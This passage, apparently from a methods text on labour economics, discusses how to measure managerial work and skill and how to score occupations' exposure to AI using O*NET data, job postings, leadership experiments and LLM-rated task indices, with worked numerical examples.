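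New kinds of work also reach O*NET late. Suppose a fifth of sales managers now supervise AI agents. Even if the next survey includes this task, its relevance would be 20%, and the 25% rule would keep it off the list. O*NET publishes a separate table of emerging tasks, which are new or revised statements proposed for future surveys. Release 31.0 updated this table for 49 occupations. The O*NET Resource Center also plans to expand work context from 57 items to 81, including new ones on remote work, digital collaboration and electronic monitoring of performance. The new items would help in studying coordination tools, but there will be no earlier data to compare them with.

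The frequency scale also has a ceiling, "hourly or more". A manager who answers 40 status questions a day would still choose that rating if software cut the number to 20. A tool that reduces coordination work could therefore have much of its effect without changing any rating.

Finally, O*NET's task lists leave out some valuable parts of managing. Putka and colleagues point out that O*NET has no lists of what psychologists call contextual performance, such as volunteering to mentor junior staff. They expect AI to affect this behaviour less than it affects tasks. If so, an index built only from task lists will overstate how much of a manager's job AI can do.

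### Job postings as an alternative

Unlike O*NET data, online job postings are recent and come from individual employers. Two advertisements for an operations manager can show that one job involves running a warehouse and the other managing software contracts. Researchers can also track how often employers ask for a task each month.

*Learning Occupational Task-Shares Dynamics for the Future of Work (2020)* did this by extracting tasks from postings, matching each posting to an occupation and counting mentions over time. The number of different tasks per occupation ranged from 1 to 2,312. "Managers, All Other" had more than 2,000, a hundred times as many as a typical O*NET list. Much of that must be because the title covers managers of every kind, so the list doesn't describe any actual manager's job.

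The number of postings that mention a task is also a poor measure of the time workers spend on it. If 60 of 100 postings for office managers mention scheduling one year and 30 do two years later, software may have taken over the scheduling, or employers may have stopped mentioning a task that every applicant expects. Postings also describe only the jobs that firms are trying to fill, which is a weakness for research on hierarchies. When a firm removes a layer of managers, it stops advertising for them, so the jobs that changed most drop out of the data.

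Putka and colleagues, writing for the O*NET programme, object mainly to the quality of job postings. Employers have no common standard for what a posting must contain, and they write postings to attract applicants, so a posting is arguably closer to marketing than to a systematic description of the job. O*NET's lists come from workers through a survey with quality controls. In their review, Putka and colleagues found no research from the past seven years that clearly addressed the quality of postings, despite their growing use. They propose a simple test in which researchers collect many postings for one type of job and have a language model check each for the features of a sound job description. A posting could pass this test without being based on any real analysis of the job.

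The programme has an interest in this comparison because it produces one of the two sources. But Putka and colleagues also describe the advantages of postings, including their detail and freshness, and would use postings that pass a quality check in several of the AI indices they propose for O*NET. O*NET already takes job titles and information on software skills from postings.

Researchers can also combine the two sources. Meisenbacher, Nestorov and Norlander (2025), in *Extracting O*NET Features from the NLx Corpus*, extract O*NET's categories from a large collection of postings to build public data on the labour market. This suggests that a study of managers could take the task list and its weights from O*NET, and use postings to see how the job differs between employers and whether it has changed since the last survey. If the postings for an occupation have changed a lot and its O*NET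 ratings date from before 2023, the researcher should treat the ratings as describing the job before AI.

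## Scoring managerial work and managerial skill

O*NET has no single rating for how much managing a job involves, so researchers combine its ratings of related items, such as coordinating other people's work or coaching them. The combined score measures the managerial content of a job. Measuring a person's managerial skill requires evidence on how teams perform under different managers.

### Choosing the items

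Acemoglu and Autor published the best-known composites in 2011. These have since become the standard indices of job tasks, according to *Explaining Differences in Routine and Nonroutine Work* (2021). They divide nonroutine cognitive work into an analytical and an interpersonal part. The interpersonal composite has three work activities: establishing and maintaining relationships, guiding and motivating subordinates, and coaching and developing others.

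Occupations differ more on some items than on others, so the composite first converts each rating into standard deviations:

z = (x − mean) / standard deviation

Here x is the occupation's importance rating for one item. The mean and standard deviation are weighted by employment, so a score of 1 means one standard deviation above the mean across workers. Acemoglu and Autor add the z-scores of the three items and standardize the total the same way.

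In October 2024, O*NET's *General and Operations Managers* page listed importance ratings of 82, 80 and 73 for the three items. The website converts the 1–5 scale to 0–100, so a rating of 80 corresponds to 4.2 on the original scale. If, for illustration, the three items have means of 65, 50 and 50 and standard deviations of 12, 18 and 16, the z-scores are 1.42, 1.67 and 1.44, which add up to 4.5. If the totals have a standard deviation of 2.6 across all workers, the occupation's final score is 1.7.

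Deming (2017), in *The Growing Importance of Social Skills in the Labor Market*, averaged four of O*NET's skills: coordination, negotiation, persuasion and social perceptiveness. The name "coordination" is misleading for a study of managers, because O*NET defines the skill as adjusting one's actions in relation to others' actions, which a line cook does without managing anyone. O*NET lists coordinating the work of others separately, as a work activity. Deming combined that activity with developing and building teams in an alternative composite called "coordinate".

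Deming used O*NET's level ratings but objected that the numbers on such a scale have no natural meaning, since a move from 3 to 4 need not be as large as a move from 4 to 5. Deming therefore replaced each score with its percentile in the 1980 workforce, divided by ten. An occupation with a score of 8 requires more social skill than the jobs that 80% of workers held in 1980. Percentiles don't assume that ratings are evenly spaced, but they hide how far apart occupations are. Two jobs in the crowded middle of the distribution can be ten percentiles apart because of a tiny difference in ratings.

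A third composite measures coordination. Lee and Makridis (2023), in *A Task-Interdependency Model Of Complex Collaboration Towards Human-Centered Crowd Work*, define an occupation's coordination intensity as the time its workers spend picking up the context of other people's tasks. For example, if one person does the first half of a task in five hours and an equally able colleague needs eight hours for the second half, the colleague spent the extra three hours understanding what the first person had done.

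O*NET doesn't record those hours, so Lee and Makridis approximate them with the unweighted average of six work activities: getting information, monitoring processes or surroundings, processing information, communicating with colleagues, organizing and prioritizing work, and coordinating the work of others. Only the last is clearly about managing. The index measures how much a job depends on other people's work, whether or not anyone reports to the worker.

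Lee and Makridis multiply each activity's importance by its frequency, where O*NET has both, before averaging. The current database has importance and level ratings for work activities but no frequencies, so anyone who rebuilds the index has to choose between importance alone and importance times level. If an activity has an importance of 4.5 and a level of 3 in one occupation, and an importance of 3.5 and a level of 5 in another, the first ranks higher on importance, but the second ranks higher on the product, by 17.5 to 13.5.

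### How the choice reorders jobs

Project management specialists would be a natural comparison for general managers. O*NET describes them as coordinating a project's schedule, staffing and budget, and guiding the work of technical staff. But in November 2024, O*NET's *Project Management Specialists* page had only a partial profile, because the programme was still collecting data. A researcher using a release from that period can't compute any of these composites for one of the occupations where coordination software seems most relevant. Using general managers' ratings instead would assume that the two jobs involve the same amount of managing, which is what the researcher wants to find out.

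The next table therefore compares O*NET's October 2024 ratings for general and operations managers with ratings for two invented jobs. The project manager runs projects whose members report to somebody else. The dispatcher works in a transport company's control room and supervises nobody. All ratings measure importance on a scale from 0 to 100.

| Work activity | General and operations managers | Project manager (invented) | Dispatcher (invented) |
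|---|---|---|---|
| Establishing and maintaining relationships | 82 | 85 | 62 |
| Guiding and motivating subordinates | 80 | 55 | 30 |
| Coaching and developing others | 73 | 45 | 40 |
| Developing and building teams | 70 | 70 | 38 |
| Coordinating the work of others | 75 | 90 | 66 |
| Getting information | 86 | 90 | 92 |
| Monitoring processes or surroundings | 73 | 65 | 90 |
| Processing information | 77 | 80 | 84 |
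| Communicating with colleagues | 84 | 92 | 90 |
| Organizing and prioritizing work | 80 | 93 | 70 |
| **Interpersonal composite** (first three) | **78.3** | 61.7 | 44.0 |
| **"Coordinate" composite** (next two) | 72.5 | **80.0** | 52.0 |
| **Coordination intensity** (last six) | 79.2 | **85.0** | 82.0 |

These scores are plain averages of importance, so the arithmetic is easy to follow. The general managers rank first on the interpersonal composite, second on the "coordinate" composite and last on coordination intensity. The dispatcher supervises nobody but scores higher than they do on coordination intensity, because four of that measure's six items are about handling information. Without the item on monitoring, the dispatcher and the general managers would tie at 80.4.

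Differences of a few points between occupations can also be due to sampling error. Freeman, Ganguli and Handel (2020) report that the scores usually come from 20 to 40 workers per occupation. Suppose the answers of 30 workers have a standard deviation of 0.8 on the 1–5 scale, or 20 points on the website's scale. One item's average then has a standard error of 3.7 points, and the gap between two occupations has a standard error of 5.2, so any gap under about 10 points on that item could be chance. Averaging several items reduces the error, but by less than it would if the items were independent, because the same workers answer all of them and those who rate one activity highly tend to rate the others highly too.

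The choice of composite should depend on what the tool does. If the software drafts schedules and follows up on status reports, the relevant activities include scheduling work, monitoring, and communicating with colleagues. General and operations managers have ratings of 70, 73 and 84 for these. The interpersonal composite includes none of them, so it would be a poor guide to where such software might matter, although it is a reasonable measure of how much of a job consists of leading people.

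### What else the composites measure

An occupation can score high for reasons other than managing. Deming found a correlation of −0.68 between an occupation's social-skill intensity and how routine it is, which weakened only to −0.56 after controlling for ten other task measures. If a study finds different trends in jobs with high social-skill scores, the cause may therefore be that the work is nonroutine, or that many earlier technologies replaced routine work.

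Deming also found that the link between social-skill intensity and wage growth from 2000 to 2012 remained about as strong when managers, health care and education were excluded. This supported Deming's argument, which concerned social skills across the whole economy. For a study of managers, it means that the measure mostly captures something other than management.

Coordination intensity has a similar problem with pay. Lee and Makridis found a correlation of 0.77 between the index and the logarithm of median hourly wages, and occupations one standard deviation higher on the index paid 46% more. They had predicted a positive link because, in their model, people who must absorb a lot of context have less time left for their own work, so firms hire more expert people and pay them more. The link held after they controlled for workers' demographics and the skills each occupation requires.

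But many well-paid professionals handle a lot of information whether or not they coordinate anyone, and the items can't distinguish information handling from coordination. The result can therefore depend on which controls a researcher adds. When Lee and Makridis related coordination intensity to language model exposure across 71 industries, the correlation was positive in the raw data and −0.31 after controls.

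Managers give similar answers about the importance of coordinating or leading others. Among general and operations managers, 57% rated it "extremely important" and 36% "very important". This item can distinguish managers from dispatchers, but it can hardly distinguish one kind of manager from another.

### Two managers with one score

O*NET groups store managers, plant superintendents, district managers and operations directors in one occupation, general and operations managers, and gives them all the same ratings. A larger survey would estimate the occupation's average more precisely, but it could not distinguish a store manager who loses half the staff every year from one in the same town who doesn't.

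Deming's model shows why the job and the person need separate variables. Two workers divide up a set of tasks, and each would ideally do those at which they are relatively better. Handing a task over loses some of its value, but less if both people have good social skills. As a result, they keep doing some tasks for themselves that they would otherwise trade. The share of such tasks is

−ln(S) / theta

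where S is the product of the two workers' social skills, each between 0 and 1, and theta is how much a worker's productivity varies from task to task. Deming treats nonroutine jobs as those with a high theta. With S at 2/3 and theta at 1, the two workers keep 41% of tasks to themselves. If they had better social skills and S were 0.9, they would keep 11%. If they had the same skills but worked in a less routine job with a theta of 2, they would keep 20%. O*NET ratings can approximate theta, because it belongs to the job. They contain nothing about S.

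Deming therefore measured S from a different source, a survey that had followed the same Americans since 1979. The measure combined how outgoing people said they were as adults, how outgoing they remembered being at age six, how many clubs they joined in high school and whether they played sports. People one standard deviation higher on it earned 10.7% more per hour, or 5.5% more after Deming controlled for their scores on a cognitive test. Deming used these crude questions only because long-running surveys of adults had not included psychologists' better tests of social skill. The questions also measure sociability rather than the ability to run a team.

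### Giving managers several teams at random

A manager with good results may just have good workers. Randomly assigning teams to managers removes this problem, and repeating the assignment with several teams shows whether the same manager keeps getting more out of different people.

Weidmann, Vecci and colleagues (2024) used this design in *How Do You Find a Good Manager?*, repeatedly reassigning managers to new teams. A good manager affected a team's performance about twice as much as a good worker did. Managers who volunteered for the role did worse than those picked by lottery, partly because the volunteers overrated themselves.

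Weidmann, Xu and Deming (2025), in *Measuring Human Leadership Skills with Artificially Intelligent Agents*, had 249 people each lead six teams of three followers. Every team had a puzzle to solve, such as identifying a rare fish and the virus that had infected it. Each member had four clues that everyone could see and four private ones, and no one had enough to solve the puzzle alone. Followers could talk only to the leader, who had to question them before time ran out, combine the clues and say how likely each of five answers was.

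Some leaders were simply better at the puzzles or faster at typing. The researchers had tested these abilities beforehand, along with fluid intelligence, which is the ability to solve unfamiliar problems. They estimated how well each team should do given the leader's abilities:

team score = g × (leader's tested abilities) + remainder

A leader's skill is their teams' actual score minus the score the tests predict, averaged across the six teams. If the tests predict that a leader's teams will score 0.2 standard deviations above average, and they actually score 0.8 above, the leader's skill is 0.6. Luck also makes these averages vary, so Weidmann and colleagues used a statistical model to separate lasting differences between leaders from chance differences between teams.

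Those lasting differences were large. Replacing an average leader with one a standard deviation better raised a team's score by about 0.65 standard deviations, or 0.55 after controlling for the tested abilities. Leaders one standard deviation above average solved 53% of the puzzles, while those one standard deviation below solved 10%, hardly better than uninformed guessing.

Good leaders asked more questions and had more back-and-forth with their teams, but they didn't write more words. They also did better on tests of fluid intelligence, reading emotions and allocating workers to tasks. Gender, age, ethnicity and education did not predict who led well, which makes it harder to approximate managerial skill from ordinary personnel records.

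The human version of the test cost $114 per participant, needed two researchers to supervise it, and required everyone to be available at the same time. For a firm with 500 managers, the direct cost would be $57,000, not counting the followers' working hours.

### Leading teams of AI agents

The same 249 people also led six teams in which AI agents built on GPT-4o, an OpenAI model from 2024, replaced the followers. About half started with the human teams and half with the AI teams, so that practice could not favour either version. The AI version ran without supervision and cost $23 per participant, so testing the 500 managers would cost $11,500.

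The two scores had a correlation of 0.81, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.72 to 0.88. After controlling for the tested abilities, the correlation was 0.69, with an interval from 0.57 to 0.81. Both figures are corrected for measurement error, so they estimate how closely the two skills would correlate without that error. Without the correction, the correlations were 0.67 and 0.52.

Researchers studying whether leading AI agents takes the same skill as leading people need the corrected figure, but a firm deciding about one manager needs the raw figure. Someone who scores one standard deviation above average on the AI test would probably be about half a standard deviation above average with human teams, but could be well above or below that.

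The two figures also give an estimate of how reliable a score from six teams is. If both versions are equally reliable, 0.52 / 0.69 = 75% of the variation in scores reflects lasting skill, and the rest is chance. The Spearman–Brown formula, which predicts how reliability changes with the length of a test, gives the reliability for other numbers of teams.

| Teams each person leads | Share of the variation that reflects lasting skill |
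|---|---|
| 1 | 34% |
| 3 | 60% |
| 6 | 75% |
| 12 | 86% |

With data from a single team, two thirds of the apparent differences in managers' skill are noise, which is a reason to distrust judgments of managers who have led only one team. Errors in the skill measure also lower the estimate of skill complementarity (beta), the extra gain that skilled managers get from the same AI, because they flatten the relationship between skill and the growth in managers' spans. With a true beta of 3 and a reliability of 75%, a simple regression of log span growth on log skill would give about 2.3.

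The AI test measures emotional skills least well. Leaders who expressed more positive feeling got better results from human teams, but this relationship was less than half as strong with AI agents. Reading emotions also mattered slightly less with AI agents, though that difference could be due to chance. A manager whose strength is calming an anxious team would therefore probably score too low. The agents also behaved more alike than people do, and some leaders remarked that good human followers filtered information better than the agents and occasionally suggested a better way to approach the puzzle.

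Weidmann and colleagues have not yet tested whether either score predicts success in an actual management job. A short puzzle with three followers involves gathering information and making a decision, which is a good part of coordination, but not hiring, developing people over several years, or dealing with someone who has stopped trying. The team size is fixed, so the test can't show how quickly a manager's results worsen as the team grows, which is what the coordination cost measures. The low price of the AI version would make it easy to vary team size by giving the same person three, six and then twelve followers.

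The subordinates in this test are AI agents, whereas in Farach's model AI agents save the manager time in managing human subordinates. A person could be excellent at questioning a team and still benefit little from software that summarizes the team's work.

### Managers who change units

When firms move managers around, the records of those moves can serve as a rough substitute for random assignment. Suppose Ann runs shop A, which sells 110 units an hour, and Ben runs shop B, which sells 100. Ann may be the better manager, or she may have the better shop. The next year they swap, and shop A sells 104 under Ben while shop B sells 106 under Ann. Each shop sells 6 more with Ann, and each manager sells 4 more in shop A. So 6 units of the original 10-unit gap came from the manager and 4 from the shop.

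With many units and years, researchers estimate all of these effects together:

output = unit effect + manager effect + year effect + chance

*Managers and Productivity in Retail* (Metcalfe, Sollaci and Syverson, 2023) applies this approach to shops. Weidmann and colleagues cite it among the evidence that good leadership raises productivity. Lazear and colleagues' estimates of the value of a good boss also rely on workers changing bosses. Minni identifies good managers by how young they were when the firm promoted them. This measure needs only personnel records, but it reflects any favouritism in the firm's promotions.

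This method uses real work and runs for years, so it can capture coaching and the effects of a manager's hiring, which laboratory experiments can't. It needs no new tests, but the firm has to share its records, move managers between units often enough and measure each unit's output. Firms can measure output in retail sales and in the computer-recorded work that Lazear and colleagues studied, but usually not in legal departments.

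The results can be imprecise even in a good setting. If sales at each shop vary by 5% a year for reasons unrelated to the manager, the 6-unit gap between Ann and Ben has a standard error of about 5 units, so a single swap is only weak evidence that one is the better manager. The method can assess managers who never move only by comparing them with others who worked in the same units.

The larger risk is that firms choose when to move managers. If head office sends its best managers to failing shops just before a planned refurbishment, they get credit for sales that the refurbishment brought in. If it sends them to shops in declining towns, they look worse than they are. Researchers can check whether a shop's sales had already begun to change before the new manager arrived. This can reveal gradual trends, but not the effect of a refurbishment that starts on the same day.

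If a manager moves after the firm adopts a coordination tool, the estimated effect mixes the manager's skill with how much the tool helps that manager. The researcher should estimate skill only from moves before adoption, even though having fewer moves makes the estimates noisier.

### Why the job score cannot replace the skill term

Researchers may be tempted to use an occupation score for s, the manager's skill in the coordination-cost model, because the score is free and covers nearly every job. Suppose supervisors in one occupation have a managerial content score of 0.8 and those in another have a score of 0.4. After both adopt the same tool, spans of control grow by 30% in the first occupation and 20% in the second. Without a residual floor, the calculation described earlier divides the logarithm of the growth ratio by the logarithm of the skill ratio, giving a beta of ln(1.5) / ln(2)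 = 0.58.

That number would be the same even if the managers in both occupations were equally skilled, in which case it would show only that the tool suits one kind of work better. The regression would also treat any difference between managers in the same occupation as chance, because the researcher has given them all the same s.

Measuring the person still leaves the problem of scale described earlier, because none of these methods produces the 0-to-1 score that the model requires. The two kinds of leader in the experiment are one standard deviation above average and one standard deviation below. As percentile ranks, they score 0.84 and 0.16, a ratio of about 5.3. If the researcher instead maps the range from three standard deviations below average to three above linearly onto 0 to 1, they score 0.67 and 0.33, a ratio of 2. If the better leader's span grew three times as much, beta would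 be 0.66 on the first scale and 1.58 on the second. A study should choose its scale before looking at the spans and also publish the result on at least one other scale.

The occupational composites are still useful for choosing which jobs to study and for comparing only managers who do similar work. A manager's s has to come from their record across several teams or from a test taken before the tool arrived.

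## Scoring tasks by what AI could do

A capability-based index scores jobs by what AI could do, whether or not anyone uses it for that work yet. To build one, researchers compare a description of AI with O*NET's description of jobs and average the results for each occupation. Early indices compared AI with workers' abilities or matched patents with tasks. Since 2023, the standard method has been to rate each task directly.

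### Abilities and patents

Felten, Raj and Seamans linked AI to the abilities that O*NET lists for every occupation, such as oral expression and finger dexterity. They first scored how closely applications of AI, such as translation and image recognition, relate to each ability. An occupation's score is then a weighted average:

score = sum of (ability's exposure × importance × level) / sum of (importance × level)

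O*NET provides the importance and level ratings. For general and operations managers, it rates the importance of oral and written expression at 4.0 out of 5, so progress in language AI raises their exposure score. But a manager uses oral expression both to dictate a memo and to calm an angry employee, and a score for the ability doesn't distinguish between these tasks.

Webb compared the text of patents with the text of O*NET's task descriptions. For example, if many AI patents describe forecasting demand, a task such as setting prices from demand forecasts gets a high score. Webb computed separate scores for software, robots and AI. Inventors may patent products that never work or that no firm buys.

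Eloundou, Manning and colleagues (2023) compared their task ratings in *GPTs are GPTs* with both indices. With pay and several older measures held constant, occupations that scored higher on Webb's AI index usually scored higher on these ratings too, but the scores from Felten and colleagues were mostly unrelated to them. They suggest this may be because Felten and colleagues start from abilities rather than adding up tasks.

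### The halving test

For the halving test described earlier, Eloundou and colleagues treat the quality of the work as unchanged if the recipient would not notice or care that AI had helped. Raters had to imagine a worker of average expertise with a laptop and the most powerful OpenAI model of the time. Their instructions described a model that could accept about 2,000 words of input and had no information about the past year unless the worker supplied it.

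| Label | Meaning | Examples from the rating instructions |
|---|---|---|
| E0 | Neither the model nor added software would halve the time at the same quality | Repairing equipment, demonstrating something in person |
| E1 | The model alone would halve the time | Summarizing a medium-length document, giving feedback on a draft |
| E2 | The model would halve the time only with additional software | Searching an organization's own records, negotiating a contract |

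Raters also had a label for tasks that need image capabilities, E3, which the researchers merged into E2 for their analysis.

E2 covers tasks with very different requirements. Building software to search a firm's records takes a programmer and access to the files. Negotiation gets the same label in the instructions, on the assumption that each side dictates its position and the model resolves the dispute, which would require many people to change how they work. Managers' tasks often need both the software and the change in habits, but the label doesn't distinguish between the two.

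The researchers concede that a threshold of one half is somewhat arbitrary. They chose it partly because raters could apply it easily. In their own trial labelling, it closely matched whether AI could do the core of a task or nearly all of it.

The threshold can also rank jobs in the wrong order by time saved. Suppose AI would save one manager 40% of the time on every task in a 40-hour week. That manager saves 16 hours but has an exposure score of 0, because no task reaches the threshold. A second manager spends 20 hours on each half of their tasks. AI would halve the time for the first half and save none on the second, so this manager saves only 10 hours but has a score of 0.5.

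Nearly identical tasks can also get different labels. Singulariki, a website that republishes O*NET data and exposure scores, lists the 2023 study's label as E1 for supervisors of housekeeping staff on its page *Plan and prepare employee work schedules*, and as E2 for restaurant hosts on its page *Prepare staff work schedules*. Scheduling therefore counts fully towards the supervisors' half-credit score but only half towards the hosts', although both need to know who is available and when.

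### Three scores for general and operations managers

The labels produce three scores for each occupation. Eloundou and colleagues present the direct score, which is the share of tasks labelled E1, as a lower bound. The half-credit score adds half the share labelled E2, and the full-credit score adds all of it. One formula gives all three:

score = share labelled E1 + w × share labelled E2

Here w is the tool credit, the weight given to a speed-up that needs more than the AI system alone. It is 0 for the direct score, 0.5 for the half-credit score and 1 for the full-credit score. As before, core tasks count double.

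For general and operations managers, Singulariki's O*NET profile lists the three scores from the 2023 study as 0.0, 0.5 and 1.0, rounded to one decimal place. The occupation currently has 17 tasks. If the 2023 list had the same 17, these scores imply that every core task was labelled E2. A single core task labelled E1 would have raised the direct score to at least 2/34 = 0.06, which rounds to at least 0.1. A single core task labelled E0 would have lowered the full-credit score to 0.94 or less, which rounds to at most 0.9.

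The table compares these labels with those of an invented, stricter rater who follows the written rules but has doubts about software that would need other people to cooperate. The first twelve tasks are the profile's core tasks, in shortened form. In this example, the other five count as supplemental.

| Task | Label implied by the published scores | Stricter rater (invented) |
|---|---|---|
| Review financial statements and activity reports | E2 | E2 |
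| Direct and coordinate departments | E2 | E0 |
| Manage the movement of goods | E2 | E2 |
| Direct administrative activities | E2 | E2 |
| Set prices or credit terms | E2 | E2 |
| Prepare staff schedules and assign duties | E2 | E1 |
| Direct budget activities | E2 | E2 |
| Work on the sales floor | E2 | E0 |
| Plan activities with other department managers | E2 | E0 |
| Select, train and evaluate staff | E2 | E0 |
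| Establish departmental policies | E2 | E2 |
| Develop marketing strategies | E2 | E1 |
| Five supplemental tasks | E2 | E2 |
| **Direct score** | **0** | **0.14** |
| **Half-credit score** | **0.50** | **0.43** |
| **Full-credit score** | **1.00** | **0.72** |

With double weight for core tasks, the total weight is 12 × 2 + 5 = 29. The stricter rater's two E1 tasks have a weight of 4, so the direct score is 4/29 = 0.14. The E2 tasks have a weight of 6 × 2 + 5 = 17. The half-credit score is therefore (4 + 8.5) / 29 = 0.43, and the full-credit score is (4 + 17) / 29 = 0.72.

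The two raters disagree on half of the core tasks, but their half-credit scores differ by only 0.07. The scores are close because the stricter rater moved two tasks up to E1 and four down to E0, and these changes partly cancelled out. A researcher who compared only the half-credit scores would conclude that the raters mostly agreed.

The implied label for O*NET's sales floor task is plainly doubtful. The task consists of things like greeting customers and stocking shelves, and the 2023 instructions assign E0 to tasks that require manual work or a lot of human interaction. Someone studying managers should read the labels for the occupations in the sample before using the averages.

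The choice of score matters even more than the labels. On the direct score, general and operations managers are level with dishwashers and roofers' helpers, who have no exposed tasks. On the full-credit score, the managers are at the 88th percentile of all occupations.

### Human raters and GPT-4

Human raters and OpenAI's GPT-4 model each applied the scheme. The human raters were the researchers themselves and contractors who had reviewed the outputs of OpenAI's models. They mostly rated O*NET's detailed work activities, usually without knowing which occupations involved them. One activity, executing financial transactions, covers both casino cashiers cashing cheques at a counter and online merchants emailing confirmations. GPT-4 rated individual tasks and was given the occupation for each.

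The human and GPT-4 labels give the average occupation similar scores. Eloundou and colleagues report 0.14, 0.30 and 0.46 from the human labels and 0.14, 0.34 and 0.55 from GPT-4's. For single tasks, the two sets of labels agreed in 80.8% of cases on whether the model alone would halve the time needed, and in 82.1% on whether the model or added software would.

The two percentages are similar, but the first is close to what chance would produce. Humans labelled about 15% of tasks E1 and GPT-4 about 14%. Two raters assigning E1 at random at those rates would agree on 0.15 × 0.14 + 0.85 × 0.86 = 75% of tasks, because most tasks are not E1. For exposure with software, the shares are 47% and 56%, and random raters would agree on only half of the tasks. The correlation between human and GPT-4 labels is also weaker for direct exposure (0.22) than for exposure with software (0.65).

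The human raters and GPT-4 had similar ideas about which work AI software might affect, but they agreed little on what the AI could do alone. A study that sets the tool credit to 0 to be cautious therefore uses the least reliable of the three scores.

The ratings also depended on the wording of the instructions. With a slightly different prompt, GPT-4 gave 24% of the tasks a different label, and the average occupation's half-credit score fell from 0.33 to 0.26.

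Asirvatham, Mokski and Shleifer (2026), in *GPT as a Measurement Tool*, are more optimistic. They tested GPT on more than 1,000 sets of human annotations and found its ratings generally indistinguishable from those of human raters, whatever the prompting strategy. But they studied problems such as rating how favourable a speech is to innovation, where the evidence is in the text. To rate exposure, a model has to judge how long a task takes and imagine software that may not exist, and a one-sentence task description includes neither. Matching human raters is also a weaker test when the humans have never done the job. Eloundou and colleagues acknowledge that good labels would need people who work in the occupation or know it well.

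The list of tasks that humans and GPT-4 had trouble scoring covers much of a manager's week. It includes meetings and negotiations, where AI would help only if several people changed their habits, and decisions and counselling, where rules or norms call for human judgment. It also includes tasks that existing software can do, such as making reservations. Financial managers and investment fund managers were among the five occupations whose scores varied most between the measures.

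### How much credit for software

The human and GPT-4 labels date from 2023, and AI has changed a lot since then. Mouchel and colleagues built a new index in 2026, using a similar test that assumes a more capable AI system. This system can browse the web, manage email and calendars, and edit documents in ordinary office software with the worker's permission, but it has no custom connections to a firm's internal systems.

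Seven open-weight AI models rated every task in O*NET. For each task, a model received up to five relevant passages from news articles and research abstracts, together with O*NET survey answers about the job, such as how often it involves face-to-face discussion. The model then split the task into two to five parts and labeled the task according to the part that takes up most of the time. The researchers averaged the seven ratings and weighted the tasks by the frequency-based time shares described earlier.

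The rule about the longest part matters for managers. Suppose a round of appraisals takes 40 hours, 12 for drafting and 28 for conversations with staff. Even if AI did all the drafting, it would save only 30% of the time, so the task is E0. A rater who thought of appraisals mainly as documents would choose E1.

The newer index has two versions. One weights the seven models equally. The other sets the weights to bring the scores closer to records of what people use Claude for. Because these records contain mostly zeros, about half the weight goes to the model that gives the lowest ratings.

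Mouchel and colleagues then varied the tool credit. The table shows how many US workers are in occupations with a score above 0.5.

| Tool credit (w) | 2023 benchmark | New index, equal weights | New index, weighted by Claude use |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 5.5 million | 13.9 million | 8.6 million |
| 0.25 | 10.5 million | 23.9 million | 16.8 million |
| 0.5 | 36.2 million | 39.0 million | 30.1 million |
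| 0.75 | 61.5 million | 46.0 million | 38.0 million |
| 1 | 74.1 million | 48.7 million | 45.0 million |

For the benchmark, which uses GPT-4's 2023 labels, the number of exposed workers rises more than thirteenfold as w goes from 0 to 1. The employment-weighted mean score rises less than fourfold, from 0.146 to 0.557. Much of the rise in the worker count comes from whole occupations crossing the 0.5 cut-off at once. General and operations managers, who number about 3.6 million, have a direct score of about 0 and a full-credit score of about 1, so their overall score is roughly equal to w. If it is exactly w, raising w from 0.5 to 0.51 adds all of them to the count. With the stricter rater's labels, they would not cross the cut-off until w reached 0.62.

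The benchmark's count changes fastest around the usual value of 0.5, rising by about 25 million between 0.25 and 0.5 and by about the same amount between 0.5 and 0.75. The new index is less sensitive to this value because its models used the software-dependent labels less often. GPT-4 gave these labels to 41.4% of tasks in 2023, while the newer models gave them to 12% to 24%. Six of the seven newer models also labelled more tasks E1 than GPT-4 did.

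Some of this is probably due to progress in AI. In the 2023 instructions, scheduling a restaurant reservation is an example of E2. In the 2026 instructions, scheduling is an example of E1, because the AI system can now use the calendar. Coordinating messages between teams through standard software is also E1, while monitoring something over a long period and managing approvals by several parties are E2. Coordination work is therefore split between the two classes, and an index from 2023 will put more of it in E2, the class whose weight is in dispute.

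Mouchel and colleagues argue that no data can settle the right tool credit, w, because it depends on how much unrealized potential should count today. That is true for a national index, but in a study of particular firms the question is partly factual, since a firm either has or has not connected its scheduling system to an AI agent. The researcher can set w to 1 for tasks where the connection exists and 0 where it doesn't, and needs judgment only to predict what firms will build later.

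### Agreement on order, disagreement on level

The choice of rating model can affect scores as much as the tool credit does. When Yin and colleagues replicated the 2023 scheme with newer models, they found a 3.6-fold gap in mean exposure between models and agreement as low as 57%. The gap was smaller in Mouchel and colleagues' sample, where the seven models' mean scores ranged from 0.205 to 0.369. Their index ranks occupations almost the same way as the 2023 benchmark, with a rank correlation of 0.92 at the usual tool credit.

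These results are compatible, because two raters can rank jobs in the same order and still disagree about how exposed they are. Suppose one rater gives three occupations scores of 0.10, 0.15 and 0.20, and another gives them 0.36, 0.54 and 0.72. The rankings are identical, but the second rater's scores are 3.6 times as high, and two of them are above 0.5, compared with none of the first rater's.

A difference in the share of tasks that two raters mark as exposed also limits how often they can agree on individual tasks. If one marks 15% and the other marks 54%, they must disagree on at least 39% of tasks, so their agreement cannot exceed 61%. An agreement of 57% would then mean that they ranked the tasks almost the same way but set different thresholds for exposure.

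The old rating instructions probably widen the gap. They refer to the most powerful OpenAI model and then describe one that can read only 2,000 words. A newer rating model could follow that description or use information about current AI from its training data, and two models that make different choices will give very different averages. The 2026 instructions describe the system in more detail, which may be one reason the gap between the seven models is smaller.

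Even so, the rest of the prompt affects the level of the scores. Mouchel and colleagues kept the models, label definitions and tool credit the same but removed the news passages, the survey answers and the requirement to split up the task. The equal-weights index's mean task score rose from 0.311 to 0.465, and the number of workers above the 0.5 threshold rose from 39.0 million to 69.0 million. The experiment removed all three together, so it can't show which of them lowered the scores.

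Adding this context also did not make the ranking of tasks match records of Claude use any better. It may therefore correct a tendency to overrate AI or make the models too cautious. The seven models are also fairly small and had to judge what much larger systems can do.

At a tool credit of 0, where the score counts only what a standalone system can do, the rank correlation between the Claude-weighted index and the benchmark drops from 0.92 to 0.54. This fits the finding that GPT-4 and human raters hardly agreed on what AI could do alone. The ranking is stable when the score counts any possible use of AI software.

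Two raters' scores can also be highly correlated across the whole economy but much less so among managerial occupations. Suppose the true scores have a standard deviation of 0.20 across all occupations and 0.08 among managerial ones, and each rater's errors have a standard deviation of 0.08. The correlation between two raters' scores would then be 0.04 / (0.04 + 0.0064) = 0.86 across the economy, but only 0.0064 / (0.0064 + 0.0064) = 0.50 among managerial occupations. The raters are equally accurate in both cases, but managerial occupations differ less from one another, so errors account for more of the variation in their scores. A study that compares managerial occupations should calculate the rank correlation within that group.

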